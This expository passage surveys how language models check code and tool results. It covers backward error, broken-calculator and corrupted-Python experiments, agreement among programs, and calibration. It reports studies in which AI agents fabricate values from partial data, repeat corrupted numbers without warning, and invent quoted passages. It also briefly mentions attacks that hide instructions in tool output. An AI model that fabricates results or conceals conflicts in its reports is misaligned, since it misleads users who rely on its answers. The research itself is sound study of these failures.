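Another check is to substitute the answer into the original equation and see how far the result is from 0, a difference called the residual. Substituting 7.45 × 10⁻⁹ into x² − 10⁸x + 1 gives about 0.25, while substituting 10⁻⁸ gives about 10⁻¹⁶. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so it can serve as a partial test oracle.

The wrong answer (0, 2) satisfies the first of the two equations exactly and misses the second by only 0.0001. A small residual means a small backward error, but on a sensitive problem the forward error can still be large. Multiplying the relative residual by the condition number shows how large. Here the relative residual is about 0.005% and the condition number is about 40,000, so the relative forward error could be as large as 200%.

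During the Second World War, the British mathematician James Wilkinson solved twelve linear equations on a desk calculator, working to ten digits. Hammarling and Higham recount that leading digits disappeared along the way, and he concluded that at most six digits of his answers could be right. He then calculated the residuals and was surprised by how small they were. He went on to develop backward error analysis in the 1950s and 1960s. According to Higham, he first used it for the roots of polynomials, though people often trace the idea to those twelve equations.

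A small residual can lead to an exact result when combined with a further argument. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to arrange equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central sphere without overlapping. It found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. In such problems, floating-point coordinates often gave them, at best, an arrangement with tiny overlaps. If these totalled less than about 10⁻²⁰, they could prove that an exact arrangement existed nearby. For a related problem about points on a sphere, they stopped at approximate solutions and suggested certifying them later with Arb, a software library for interval arithmetic. Such a certification would be a computer-assisted proof, though not necessarily one written in a formal language.

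### Does a mistranslated program solve a nearby question?

The lecture notes *Forward and backward error* express the idea behind backward error as a question: "What is the problem that our algorithm actually (exactly) solved?" The same question applies to a program based on a misread word problem. The bakery program with the minus sign exactly solves a different problem, in which the grocery store takes six more loaves instead of returning six.

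The analogy helps to distinguish between how far the program strayed and how much that affects the result. Two definitions of "employee" might give nearly the same average wage, while two definitions of "unemployed" might give very different unemployment rates.

Backward error also offers a sensible standard for judging answers to vague questions. Higham points out that an answer is as good as one can expect if its backward error is no larger than the uncertainty in the data. Likewise, if the bakery's owner never said whether the returned loaves were on consignment, 74 and 68 are both reasonable answers, and a careful assistant would state which assumption it had made.

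The analogy fails because questions, unlike numbers, have no obvious measure of distance, so "the smallest change to the input" has no clear meaning for them. Applying the numerical measure to the bakery problem gives an absurd result. If the bakery had baked 192.9 loaves, sold 96.3 and 40.4, and taken back 5.8, the right answer would be 62, which is what the faulty program gave. Each figure differs from the real one by less than 4%, so by this measure the program solved a nearby problem. But the program used the real figures and subtracted the returned loaves instead of adding them, and no percentage describes the size of that mistake.

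The number of changed words is also a poor measure of how much a question has changed. Replacing "mean" with "median" changes one word and can change the answer completely, while rephrasing the whole question may leave the answer the same. Without an agreed measure of distance between questions, we can't define the smallest change to the question that would make the computed answer exact. We therefore can't estimate the error in the answer by multiplying a backward error by a condition number.

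Some wrong programs may not answer any sensible question, such as one that adds a number of loaves to a price in dollars. Numerical analysis has a similar problem, which Higham illustrates by multiplying a column of numbers by a row to produce a table. After rounding, there may be no column and row that would produce that table exactly, so its backward error is undefined. Analysts then allow for small changes to the output as well as the input.

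Rounding errors differ from a model's errors in interpreting a question mainly because rounding errors have a known limit. Each basic operation normally adds a relative error of at most about 10⁻¹⁶, so an analyst can often bound the backward error before the program runs.

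## Whether the model notices a wrong result

When a program finishes, the model reads the output and either accepts it or looks for a mistake. If the program produced a wrong result without an error message, this is the model's last chance to catch it before the user sees the answer.

Detection means treating the output as a sign that something is wrong, and recovery means going on to reach the right answer. A model can detect a problem without recovering. Suppose a program for the bakery problem adds the loaves sold to the loaves returned and then subtracts the loaves baked, which gives 93 + 39 + 6 − 200 = −62. The model flags the negative number of loaves as impossible, reverses the subtraction and reports 62 instead of the correct answer, 74.

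A model can easily detect an error message, but it can detect a wrong number only if it has an expected result to compare it with. If a bakery bakes 200 loaves and sells 132, 68 are left. A rough estimate of 70 would rule out −62 and 620, but not 62. Bai and colleagues concluded from individual cases that when code runs without an error, its output can look valid and lead a model to stop reasoning too early.

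### A broken calculator

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave five models 300 equations such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a calculator's output. In the main test the calculator was always wrong. If the right answer was 25, it might show 21 (a changed digit), 205 (a changed magnitude) or −25 (a changed sign).

GPT-3.5 got 98.7% of the equations right with a working calculator and 22.7% with a broken one. It often copied the wrong output and made up a justification. It could reach 85.3% with no calculator, but that prompt included worked examples and the broken-calculator prompt did not, so comparing the two scores exaggerates the harm. The next table compares results when the models reasoned step by step without examples. For the last column, the prompt also warned in two sentences that the tool can sometimes be wrong and that the model should verify its output.

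| Model | No calculator | Broken calculator | Broken calculator and warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 80% | 46% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 86% | 89% |
| Command-R | 52% | 29% | 42% |
| Command-R+ | 76% | 60% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90% | 93% | 95% |

The broken calculator hurt the weaker models most, and the warning also helped them most. Command-R+ did better with a broken calculator and a warning than with no calculator, possibly because most of the digits in a wrong output were still right.

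Sun and colleagues also asked the models to accept or reject each output. GPT-4 and Gemini were best at spotting a changed sign, while GPT-3.5 and Command-R were best at spotting a changed magnitude. Rejections depended more on how many characters had changed than on the size of the error. By that pattern, a model would catch 4,999 in place of 5,000 more easily than it would catch 9,000. The larger models could reject most wrong outputs for equations they couldn't solve, so a model doesn't always need the right answer to detect a wrong result.

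### A fault in the middle of a task

An agent halfway through a long task has to follow a plan as well as judge results, unlike a model judging a single sum. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models on 24 long tasks using simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. Some of the 1,920 trials had no fault. In the rest, Kraishan made one tool call go wrong once.

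Three of the faults produced an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter. In the fourth, the call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number 20% to 60% too high or too low.

| What the tool returned | How often the agent treated it as a problem |
| --- | --- |
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

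The three explicit errors had almost identical detection rates, even though they called for different responses. The last row suggests that agents caught some of the wrong values by chance. If they raised an alarm 26.8% of the time regardless of what the tool returned, they noticed only about 44% of the wrong values, compared with 88% of the errors.

Kraishan counted a trial as a recovery if the files, bookings and other records ended up the same as in a run without a fault. That happened in 60.4% of the trials with a wrong value. Two runs without any fault matched only 63.3% of the time, so the wrong values seem to have done almost no damage to the records. But the records don't change when an agent only reads a wrong value and repeats it to the user. The error is then in the agent's report, which is all that matters to someone who asked a question.

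Overall, agents also recovered about as often whether or not they noticed the fault (55.6% of trials when they did, 55.7% when they didn't). Within each type of fault, agents that noticed it recovered somewhat more often, but part of that gap was due to differences between the models.

These tools were simulated services, not an interpreter running the agent's own code. A language model classified whether each agent had noticed the fault based on what the agent wrote next, so an agent that had doubts but didn't write them down counted as not noticing. The model's classifications matched Kraishan's on 86% of the 92 trials that Kraishan had also classified by hand.

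### Half a table

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents real files, databases and a command line where they could run Python. They tested the agents on 30 tasks with nine kinds of fault, for 2,100 runs in all. They counted a result as fabricated if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent said the data were unavailable or gave no result.

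When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a fabricated answer. When the operating system denied access to a file, 15.3% of runs ended in a fabricated answer and 78.1% in an honest failure. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up correctly but reported total revenue "across all rows" as $32,000, when the true total was $48,750. It should have checked whether the table was complete.

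To check that the missing data caused the difference, Kaynar and colleagues made the same tool fail at the same point but varied what it returned. Models fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, compared with 16.0% when it returned a message that the data were unavailable. The effect was large for DeepSeek-V4 (25% against 0%) and small for the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B (37% against 33%).

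### When Python prints the wrong number

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), fourteen models wrote Python programs for 300 arithmetic problems, and a real interpreter ran them. The researchers then multiplied every number the program printed by a fixed factor from 0.5 to 2. In half the problems, they also flipped the sign.

On average, the models gave a corrupted number as their answer in 35.5% of runs. The rate was almost as high, 33.5%, on problems they could usually solve without a tool. It ranged from 4.9% for Muse-Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. Models accepted 56.3% of the corrupted numbers when the sign was right and 14.7% when it was wrong. They were also misled more often on logarithms (57.1%) than on addition (13.0%), where a rough estimate is easier.

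The researchers repeated the test with seven models on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers that Gao and colleagues built for PAL. The models accepted the wrong number in 21.5% of runs, although this time the wrong number always had the correct sign.

Some models repeated a wrong number even though their reasoning mentioned a conflict. The smaller of two Qwen reasoning models repeated a corrupted number in 355 runs. Its final reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of those runs and included the right value in 73%, but none of its answers included a warning. When the larger model repeated a corrupted number, 7% of its answers included a warning. Across all 14 models, including tests with larger errors, only 1.6% of the answers that repeated a corrupted number included a warning.

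Six of the models accepted wrong numbers in 40.2% of runs when the numbers came from Python, but in only 1.8% when the user supplied the same numbers in the question. This comparison measures more than trust, because the models had a tool only in the first case, where they also had instructions to use it. A model that works out the right answer but reports Python's may partly be following those instructions.

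Three of the models appear to have contained the information needed to catch the error. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity just after the model had read Python's output. The classifiers separated correct outputs from corrupted ones almost perfectly, but this does not show that the models used the difference when they answered.

A model may also have no result to read, and its final answer can hide this. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, describe a model that gave correct values from electronics datasheets without opening them and made up the passages it claimed to quote. A setting meant to keep its answers in a fixed format had disabled its tools, and the problem was visible only in the log of tool calls.

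### Does a warning help?

The warning about the calculator raised GPT-3.5's score by 35 points. Kraishan tried something similar, adding a line that told agents to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. Claude Haiku 4.5, run with and without extended thinking, detected 60.6% of wrong values before the line was added and 59.6% after.

Kraishan suggests that the tasks explain the difference, because the 2024 models judged a single output and the agents had to notice a fault while carrying out a plan. The wording may also matter, since the 2024 line was a warning that the tool could be wrong, while Kraishan's was only a request to check. The agents' standard prompt also already mentioned tools behaving unexpectedly. Finally, the 2024 models could redo the calculator's sums, whereas an agent may have no information that contradicts a share price that is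 30% too high.

Tests on ToolMaze, a set of tasks with simulated tools, give some support to these last two explanations. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used it to test nine models. The wrong results the tools returned had flaws that an agent could in principle recognise, such as a contradiction, a missing field or a physically impossible value. A longer prompt warned agents that tools might return unexpected data and told them to check for missing fields, unreasonable values and wrong types.

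When a second call would have fixed the fault, this prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's task completion rate from 7% to 43% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 6% to 28%. MiniMax-M2.7's stayed at about 9%. So a warning can help agents in the middle of a task, at least when it specifies what to look for and the model can use it. Even with the longer prompt, the nine models' recovery rate was 37 percentage points lower for wrong results than for explicit errors.

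Prompts had mixed effects in the other experiments too. Six models accepted wrong numbers from Python 40.2% of the time, and 30.4% of the time when told to resolve conflicts by making further tool calls. The rate fell by 29 points for GPT-5.4-nano and stayed about the same for Gemma 4 31B. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report when data was unavailable and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when agents were denied access to a file, but went from 38% to 40% when they got only partial data, presumably because agents that thought they had the whole table didn't realize they were inventing anything.

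### Stronger models and longer reasoning

Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often on average, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered about equally often. Only the Qwen pair differed clearly in both noticing faults and changing the next action, so this is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

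In other experiments, however, models that reasoned fabricated less and accepted fewer wrong numbers. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning in text before acting, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% with partial data. In the corrupted Python test, the ordinary version of the larger Qwen model accepted 37.9% of wrong numbers, while the reasoning version accepted 19.2%.

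Differences in measurement may explain some of the disagreement. Kraishan's method relied on agents stating their doubts, but the Qwen reasoning models often left their doubts about Python's output out of their answers. The comparisons also differ, since one is between the same model with and without its written reasoning, and the other is between a reasoning model and a related ordinary model that was trained differently.

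General ability seems to help less with catching faults than with completing tasks. Among the six open-weight models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with an 18-point gain in tasks completed without faults, but only a 5-point gain in recovery. In the experiment with real files, Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% of runs against 67.6%) but fabricated answers more than three times as often. In *When the Tool Decides*, a 2026 study of agents that could consult a neural network trained on graphs, stronger models adopted the network's output more completely, even when they could have found a better answer themselves.

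### Distrusting a correct result

A model can also reject a correct result. This is easy to miss in an experiment where the tool is always wrong, because a model that rejects everything gets a perfect detection score. Sun and colleagues therefore asked models to accept or reject a mix of 300 correct and 300 wrong calculator outputs. Warnings and other hints made the smaller models reject far too many correct outputs. When models reasoned step by step, most of their mistakes were false rejections, which happened because the models miscopied the equation.

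Prompts for agents can also lower accuracy when tool results are correct. When Yang and colleagues told models to compare tool results with their existing knowledge, the models accepted wrong results less often, but their accuracy with correct web search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. Their accuracy with correct Python output did not fall. A second model that checks the first can also reject correct answers. An early version of Kaynar and colleagues' monitor rejected 118 answers, including 46 that were wrong and 39 that were right.

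How much a model should trust a result from Python depends on how reliable the model's own work is. Suppose it gets 85% of sums right in text and 99% right with a program, and that the two kinds of mistakes are independent. When the two answers differ, the program is right about 94% of the time, so the model should normally accept the program's result. If only 80% of its programs are right, that figure drops to 38%, and the text answer is more likely to be correct.

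A working interpreter almost never miscalculates, so Li and colleagues trained models not to recalculate its results. The models that accepted Python's corrupted numbers were applying a rule that usually works, but they should still have mentioned the conflict. In ordinary use, a wrong number from Python is much more likely to come from a faulty program or data than from the interpreter.

None of these experiments tested how well a model notices a mistake in its own program. Such a mistake may be harder to notice than a corrupted output, because the misreading that caused it also affects how the model judges the output.

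Unnoticed wrong values are also a security risk when an attacker can edit the data a program reads, because the attacker can choose a plausible false number. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) lists trust in malicious tool output among the ways agents fail and describes attacks that hide instructions to the model in that output.

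## When agreement between programs is evidence

Running the same program again proves almost nothing, because the bakery program with the minus sign prints 62 every time. Having a model write several programs from scratch and comparing their answers is more useful. If one prints 62 and another prints 74, at least one of them is wrong, unless the question has two right answers. If both print 74, the user has some reason to believe that answer, but how much depends on whether the programs tend to make the same mistakes.

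### What two matching answers are worth

Suppose each of two programs is wrong 20% of the time, their errors are independent, and a wrong program is equally likely to print any of ten wrong values. Both are right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Both print the same wrong value 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.4% of the time. They agree on 64.4% of questions, and 99.4% of those shared answers are right (64 ÷ 64.4).

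Now suppose half of each program's errors come from shared misreadings. On 10% of questions, both programs misread the question in the same way and print the same wrong number. On the other 90%, each makes an independent error one time in nine, which keeps its overall error rate at 20%. Both programs are then right on 0.9 × (8/9)² = 71.1% of questions. They print the same wrong answer on the 10% they both misread and, by coincidence, on another 0.1%. When they agree, they are right about 88% of the time (71.1 ÷ 81.2).

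Each program is as accurate as before, but a matching answer is now 20 times as likely to be wrong. The programs also agree more often, on 81% of questions instead of 64%, so someone who looked only at the agreement rate would prefer the worse pair.

Writing more programs doesn't solve the problem. With a very large number of them, the most common answer would be right on the 90% of questions where the programs are based on a correct reading, and wrong on the 10% where they all share a misreading. Unanimous agreement also becomes weaker evidence as the group grows, because each added program is another chance for a slip to break agreement on a correctly read question, while agreement on a misread question is certain. When ten programs all agree, they are right only 73% of the time.

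Agreement is also weaker evidence when there are fewer possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so even with independent errors, two agreeing programs would be right 94% of the time instead of 99.4%.

### Measuring calibration

In self-consistency, a method Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model answers a question several times and the most common answer becomes the final one. The share of attempts that gave this answer can serve as the model's confidence. If seven out of ten bakery programs print 74, the confidence is 70%.

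To measure calibration, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, then compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), and answers another 40 with 50% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). The gap is 10 points in both bins, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.1.

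A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence figures are useful. A model that gets 70% of questions right and always reports 70% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

### Code and calibration in 2023

*Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know* (Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues, 2023) compared the calibration of PAL programs with that of chain of thought. The study tested four models on five datasets: GSM8K, GSM-Hard, and sets of questions about counting objects, working out dates and repeating words in a pattern. Each model answered each question ten times with each method.

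Code gave the lower calibration error in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. These included all ten combinations for the two OpenAI models, but only five of the ten for two of Meta's LLaMA 2 models.

Part of the improvement probably came from higher accuracy. When OpenAI's text-davinci-003 counted objects, code raised its accuracy from 59% to 98% and cut its calibration error from 0.29 to 0.02. A model that is nearly always right and nearly always gives the same answer is bound to be well calibrated. But after controlling for accuracy, Kabra and colleagues still found that code improved calibration for the OpenAI models, though not for LLaMA.

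Calibration can also improve while accuracy falls. On GSM8K, code reduced gpt-3.5-turbo's calibration error from 0.05 to 0.03, so its confidence was a slightly better guide to whether an answer was correct. But its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.4%.

Agreement between programs is informative only if the model's attempts could have differed. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. At a low temperature, a model nearly always picks its most likely wording, so ten attempts can be nearly identical. When the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model wrote programs for GSM8K, its calibration error was 0.036 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.257 at 0.1.

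### Asking a model how sure it is

Ten attempts take about ten times as much compute as one. One option that takes less is to use the probability the model assigned to its own output, but *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) describes these raw probabilities as poorly calibrated. Another is to prompt the model for a confidence estimate.

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how tools affect this stated confidence in a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They looked at questions that the model got wrong both with and without tools. On AIME 2024, its average confidence in its wrong answers fell from 97% when it worked in text to 87% after reinforcement learning had taught it to use a code interpreter. With web search, its confidence in wrong answers rose instead, from 88% to 95% on one set of factual questions.

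The researchers' explanation is that an interpreter sometimes returns an error message, which is a sign that something is wrong. A search engine nearly always returns something, and the act of searching may itself make the model more confident. Training may also explain some of the drop in confidence with code, but probably not all of it, because prompting the untrained model to use code lowered the figure to 92%. That prompt also lowered the model's accuracy from 12% to 4%.

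A model that is 87% confident in its wrong answers is still badly overconfident. The trained model got only 18% of the AIME 2024 problems right, and its calibration error was 0.69. On the easier MATH-500 problems, the error was 0.15. Further training that rewarded accurate confidence as well as right answers reduced these errors to 0.57 and 0.06. Xuan and colleagues ran the code tests only on this 3-billion-parameter model, and much larger models may behave differently.

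### Comparing programs on many inputs

When the model writes a general program, such as one that sorts any list, two versions can be compared on thousands of inputs. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, used this to put a lower limit on a model's error rate. Let e be the chance that a program the model writes gives the wrong output for a typical input, and let d be the chance that two such programs give different outputs. If every input has only one right output, the programs can differ only when at least one of them is wrong. The chance of that is at most e + e, so

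d ≤ 2e

If two programs disagree 30% of the time, the error rate must be at least 15%. But the error rate could be anything from 0 to 100% if they never disagree.

The researchers had 16 models write ten programs for each task in MBPP and HumanEval, two collections of short Python exercises. The programs disagreed on about two thirds of the tasks where some of them made errors. The table shows by how much agreement reduced the average error rate.

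| | MBPP | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All tasks | 30% | 11% |
| Tasks on which the programs showed no disagreement | 19% | 5% |

So agreement was evidence, but much weaker evidence than it would have been if the programs' errors were independent. Valentin and colleagues note that task descriptions in these collections can be ambiguous, so some of the remaining errors may be reasonable readings of the task.

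More programs caught more errors, with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task revealed 40% of the tasks with errors, ten revealed 72% and fifty revealed 81%. A higher temperature also helped, because it made the programs more varied.

A system can also use agreement to decide when not to answer. In *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku each write 50 programs for every problem in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. They grouped programs that gave identical outputs on a set of generated inputs, even if the code looked completely different, and used the largest group's share of the programs as the measure of confidence.

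Always choosing a program from the largest group raised accuracy from 34% to 49%. When the system answered only if that group reached a minimum size, it solved 31% of the problems with an error rate of no more than 2%. But the researchers chose the minimum size to meet that 2% limit on these same problems, so the error rate could be higher on new ones.

Ravuri and Amarasinghe also prove that, with many samples, the measured share is unlikely to be far from the true share. By their formula, a program that a model writes 30% of the time has less than one chance in 6,000 of making up half of 100 samples. This guarantee covers how often the model writes the program, not whether the program is right.

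### N-version programming

Engineers were comparing independently written programs long before language models existed. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting one another. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. If the versions fail independently, a wrong majority quickly becomes very unlikely as more versions are added.

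In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, many of them in geometric calculations.

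*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes a partial replication by Les Hatton, who used a different benchmark and also found that the versions didn't fail independently. Hatton argued that several versions can still be more reliable than one.

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of the programmers. They gave the original specification to 23 models, running in five coding tools, and asked each for a version in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. Of these programs, 27 never failed on a million random inputs. But two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, when about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

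Nearly all the joint failures seem to come from one mistake. The paper's figures imply that 16 programs, from different tools and in all three languages, failed on exactly the same 419 inputs. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle sometimes contains them. For example, (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

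An error that affects 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of getting through 200 random tests unnoticed.

Majority voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. One very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, had raised the single-program average from about 173 to 387, but two better programs could outvote it. Voting didn't help when at least two of the three programs had the circle mistake.

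### Agents that repeat one another's mistakes

In Mehta's study of software bugs, GPT-5 submitted five wrong patches each for 19 of the 50 bugs, and the five tended to be alike. They scored 0.85 on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.53 for patches to different bugs. This suggests that the agent kept arriving at the same wrong fix, although any two patches for the same bug are likely to be more alike than patches for different bugs. Still, taking five similar patches as a sign of reliability would have been a mistake on these bugs.

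Switching models often would not have helped either. The paper's figures imply that Llama 4 also submitted five wrong patches for about 17 of those 19 bugs, when chance alone would give 12 or 13. On eight of the 50 bugs, all four models failed every attempt.

*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) reports a larger overlap of errors in security work. Four agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, each read the code behind 2,737 warnings from vulnerability scanners and decided which warnings were genuine. All four misjudged the same 574 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if their errors had been independent.

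One PHP project accounted for 265 of the 574 joint errors, and its answer key may be faulty. Only 5% of the project's warnings are labelled genuine, but the agents judged 58% to be genuine and pointed to code that does look exploitable. Without that project, the agents were jointly wrong on 309 warnings, still almost five times the roughly 65 expected. These agents searched and read code without running it, so the result shows that different models make the same errors of judgment but doesn't show that their programs share bugs.

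Errors can overlap simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two agents never err on the easy half of a set of questions and each err 40% of the time on the hard half. Each is wrong on 20% of all questions, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4%. But both are wrong on 8%, even if neither influences the other and they share no particular misconception. Agreement on a hard question is therefore weaker evidence than the agents' average accuracy suggests.

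The agents in Dar's study also worked in similar ways. When two different models investigated the same warning, their steps were twice as similar as when one model investigated two different warnings. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order but reached opposite verdicts.

### Which differences help

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) examines what makes programs fail on different inputs from one another. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and simulated majority votes among the rest.

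A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. The researchers calculate that this was 44% of the gain voting would have brought if the programs had failed independently. The table shows how the 44% figure changed when all five programs had something in common.

| | All five the same | At least two different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
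| Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |

Using different models helped most, and using different languages helped somewhat. Changing the prompt style made little difference, even though one of the three styles asked for an unconventional solution. The choice of models also matters. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures of any pair, and votes among five of their programs achieved 69% of the possible gain.

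However, no combination did better than the best single model. Votes that combined programs from GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini were right 97% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-OSS alone. Someone with access to the strongest model may gain nothing from a vote. A second model can still be a useful check, because the user knows to look more closely when their answers differ.

Programs can also be less varied than their outputs suggest. In one problem about a grid, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns. Nogueira and colleagues read the code and found that most of the programs relied mistakenly on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged.

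Using different models helps little when the question leads them all to make the same assumption. Ten programs from ten models could all print 74 for the bakery problem even if the store had the returned loaves on consignment. Clarifying the question can help more than adding another program. In Ravuri and Amarasinghe's tests on HumanEval, the model was confident but wrong on four tasks, each time because it misunderstood the description. After the researchers added one clarifying sentence to each description, the model solved all four with high confidence.

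## Whether the code justifies the answer

Matching outputs can give a user some reason to believe an answer without reading any of the programs. A user who does look at a program might take it to show any of these things:

- The program produced the answer.
- What the program did is a good reason to believe the answer.
- The model's account of what it ran is true.

Any one of them can hold while another fails.

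### A minimum found by trying values

Suppose a user asks for the smallest value of x² + 16/x when x is positive. A model writes this line, which tries 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 10:

```python
print(min((i/100)**2 + 16/(i/100) for i in range(1, 1001)))   # 12.0
```

The program correctly gave 12 as the smallest value, but it tried only 1,000 of the infinitely many numbers the question covers. Its output doesn't rule out a smaller value between two of those numbers or beyond 10.

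A line of algebra does:

x² + 16/x − 12 = (x − 2)²(x + 4)/x

When x is positive, the right-hand side is never negative, so x² + 16/x is never less than 12. It equals 12 when x is 2.

If the question has 16,000 in place of 16, the same search prints 1700.0. The true minimum is 1,200, at x = 20, which is outside the range the program tried. Both runs end normally and print one plausible number. If the program had also printed where it found the minimum, a reader could have suspected the error, because x = 10 is the upper end of the range.

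### When a program determines the answer

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it shows how the model actually reached its answer. A chain of thought can be unfaithful, because a model can write plausible steps that had little effect on its answer. In PAL, the program's output was the answer, so the program was necessarily a true record of where the answer came from.

*Logic-LM* (2023) applies this idea to logic problems. A language model translates the problem into a symbolic language, and a conventional program called a solver works out the result by following fixed rules. A final step turns the result back into ordinary language. According to the paper, the reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful if the translation is correct.

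That condition conflates whether the answer is right with whether the code faithfully records how it was produced. The bakery program with the minus sign mistranslates the question, so its answer is wrong, but it still accurately records how 62 was computed. Even a program that consists only of `print(74)` completely determines its answer, but it gives no reason to believe that answer.

Solvers usually offer more than that. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) uses an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together. Such a solver can test whether a conclusion follows from some facts by checking whether the facts could be true while the conclusion is false. If it proves this is impossible, it has covered every case, unlike the search for a minimum. According to the paper, the model can still make mistakes in translation, and some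 questions have no unique answer.

A program gives weaker support for an answer when a model is free to interpret the program's output. *Logic-LM* allows either fixed rules or a language model to turn the solver's result into an answer. With fixed rules, the result determines the answer, but a language model can misstate the result. Today's assistants can also ignore the result, as GPT-5 did when its program found the correct solution and it still gave its earlier wrong answer.

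Yang and colleagues in effect tested whether answers depend on the code's output when they corrupted the numbers that Python printed. In nearly two thirds of runs, the printed number didn't determine the answer. That was fortunate because the number was wrong, but it also means that a user who sees a program above an answer can't assume that the answer came from the program.

### Tool-Induced Myopia

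Fatahi Bayat and colleagues studied what happens to a model's reasoning when the program produces the right answer. They call it Tool-Induced Myopia when access to a tool narrows the reasoning to what the tool can compute. A model might try many cases instead of giving a proof, or stop as soon as the code returns something plausible. Using Python to evaluate one expression in an otherwise complete derivation doesn't count.

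For the study they built PYMATH, a set of 1,679 competition problems, most of them from Omni-MATH. GPT-5 selected the problems by judging that Python would help with each one but couldn't solve it without further reasoning. The researchers tested seven models on 1,000 of the problems and kept the rest for training. They used four measures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of final answers that are correct.
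- **Win rate** is how often GPT-5, acting as judge, prefers one version's solution when it compares a model's solutions with and without the interpreter.
- **Miss rate** is the share of the steps in a reference solution that the model's solution leaves out.
- **Step accuracy** comes from a process reward model, a model trained on about 800,000 labelled steps to spot faulty ones.

The last three cover only problems with correct final answers, so they measure how the models reasoned and not whether they succeeded.

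The interpreter raised average accuracy by 5.5 points, but the judge preferred the solutions written without it 52.4% of the time, and step accuracy fell from 76.7% to 71.1%.

| Model | Accuracy without interpreter | Accuracy with interpreter | Judge preferred the solution with interpreter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 50.9% |
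| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 58.6% |

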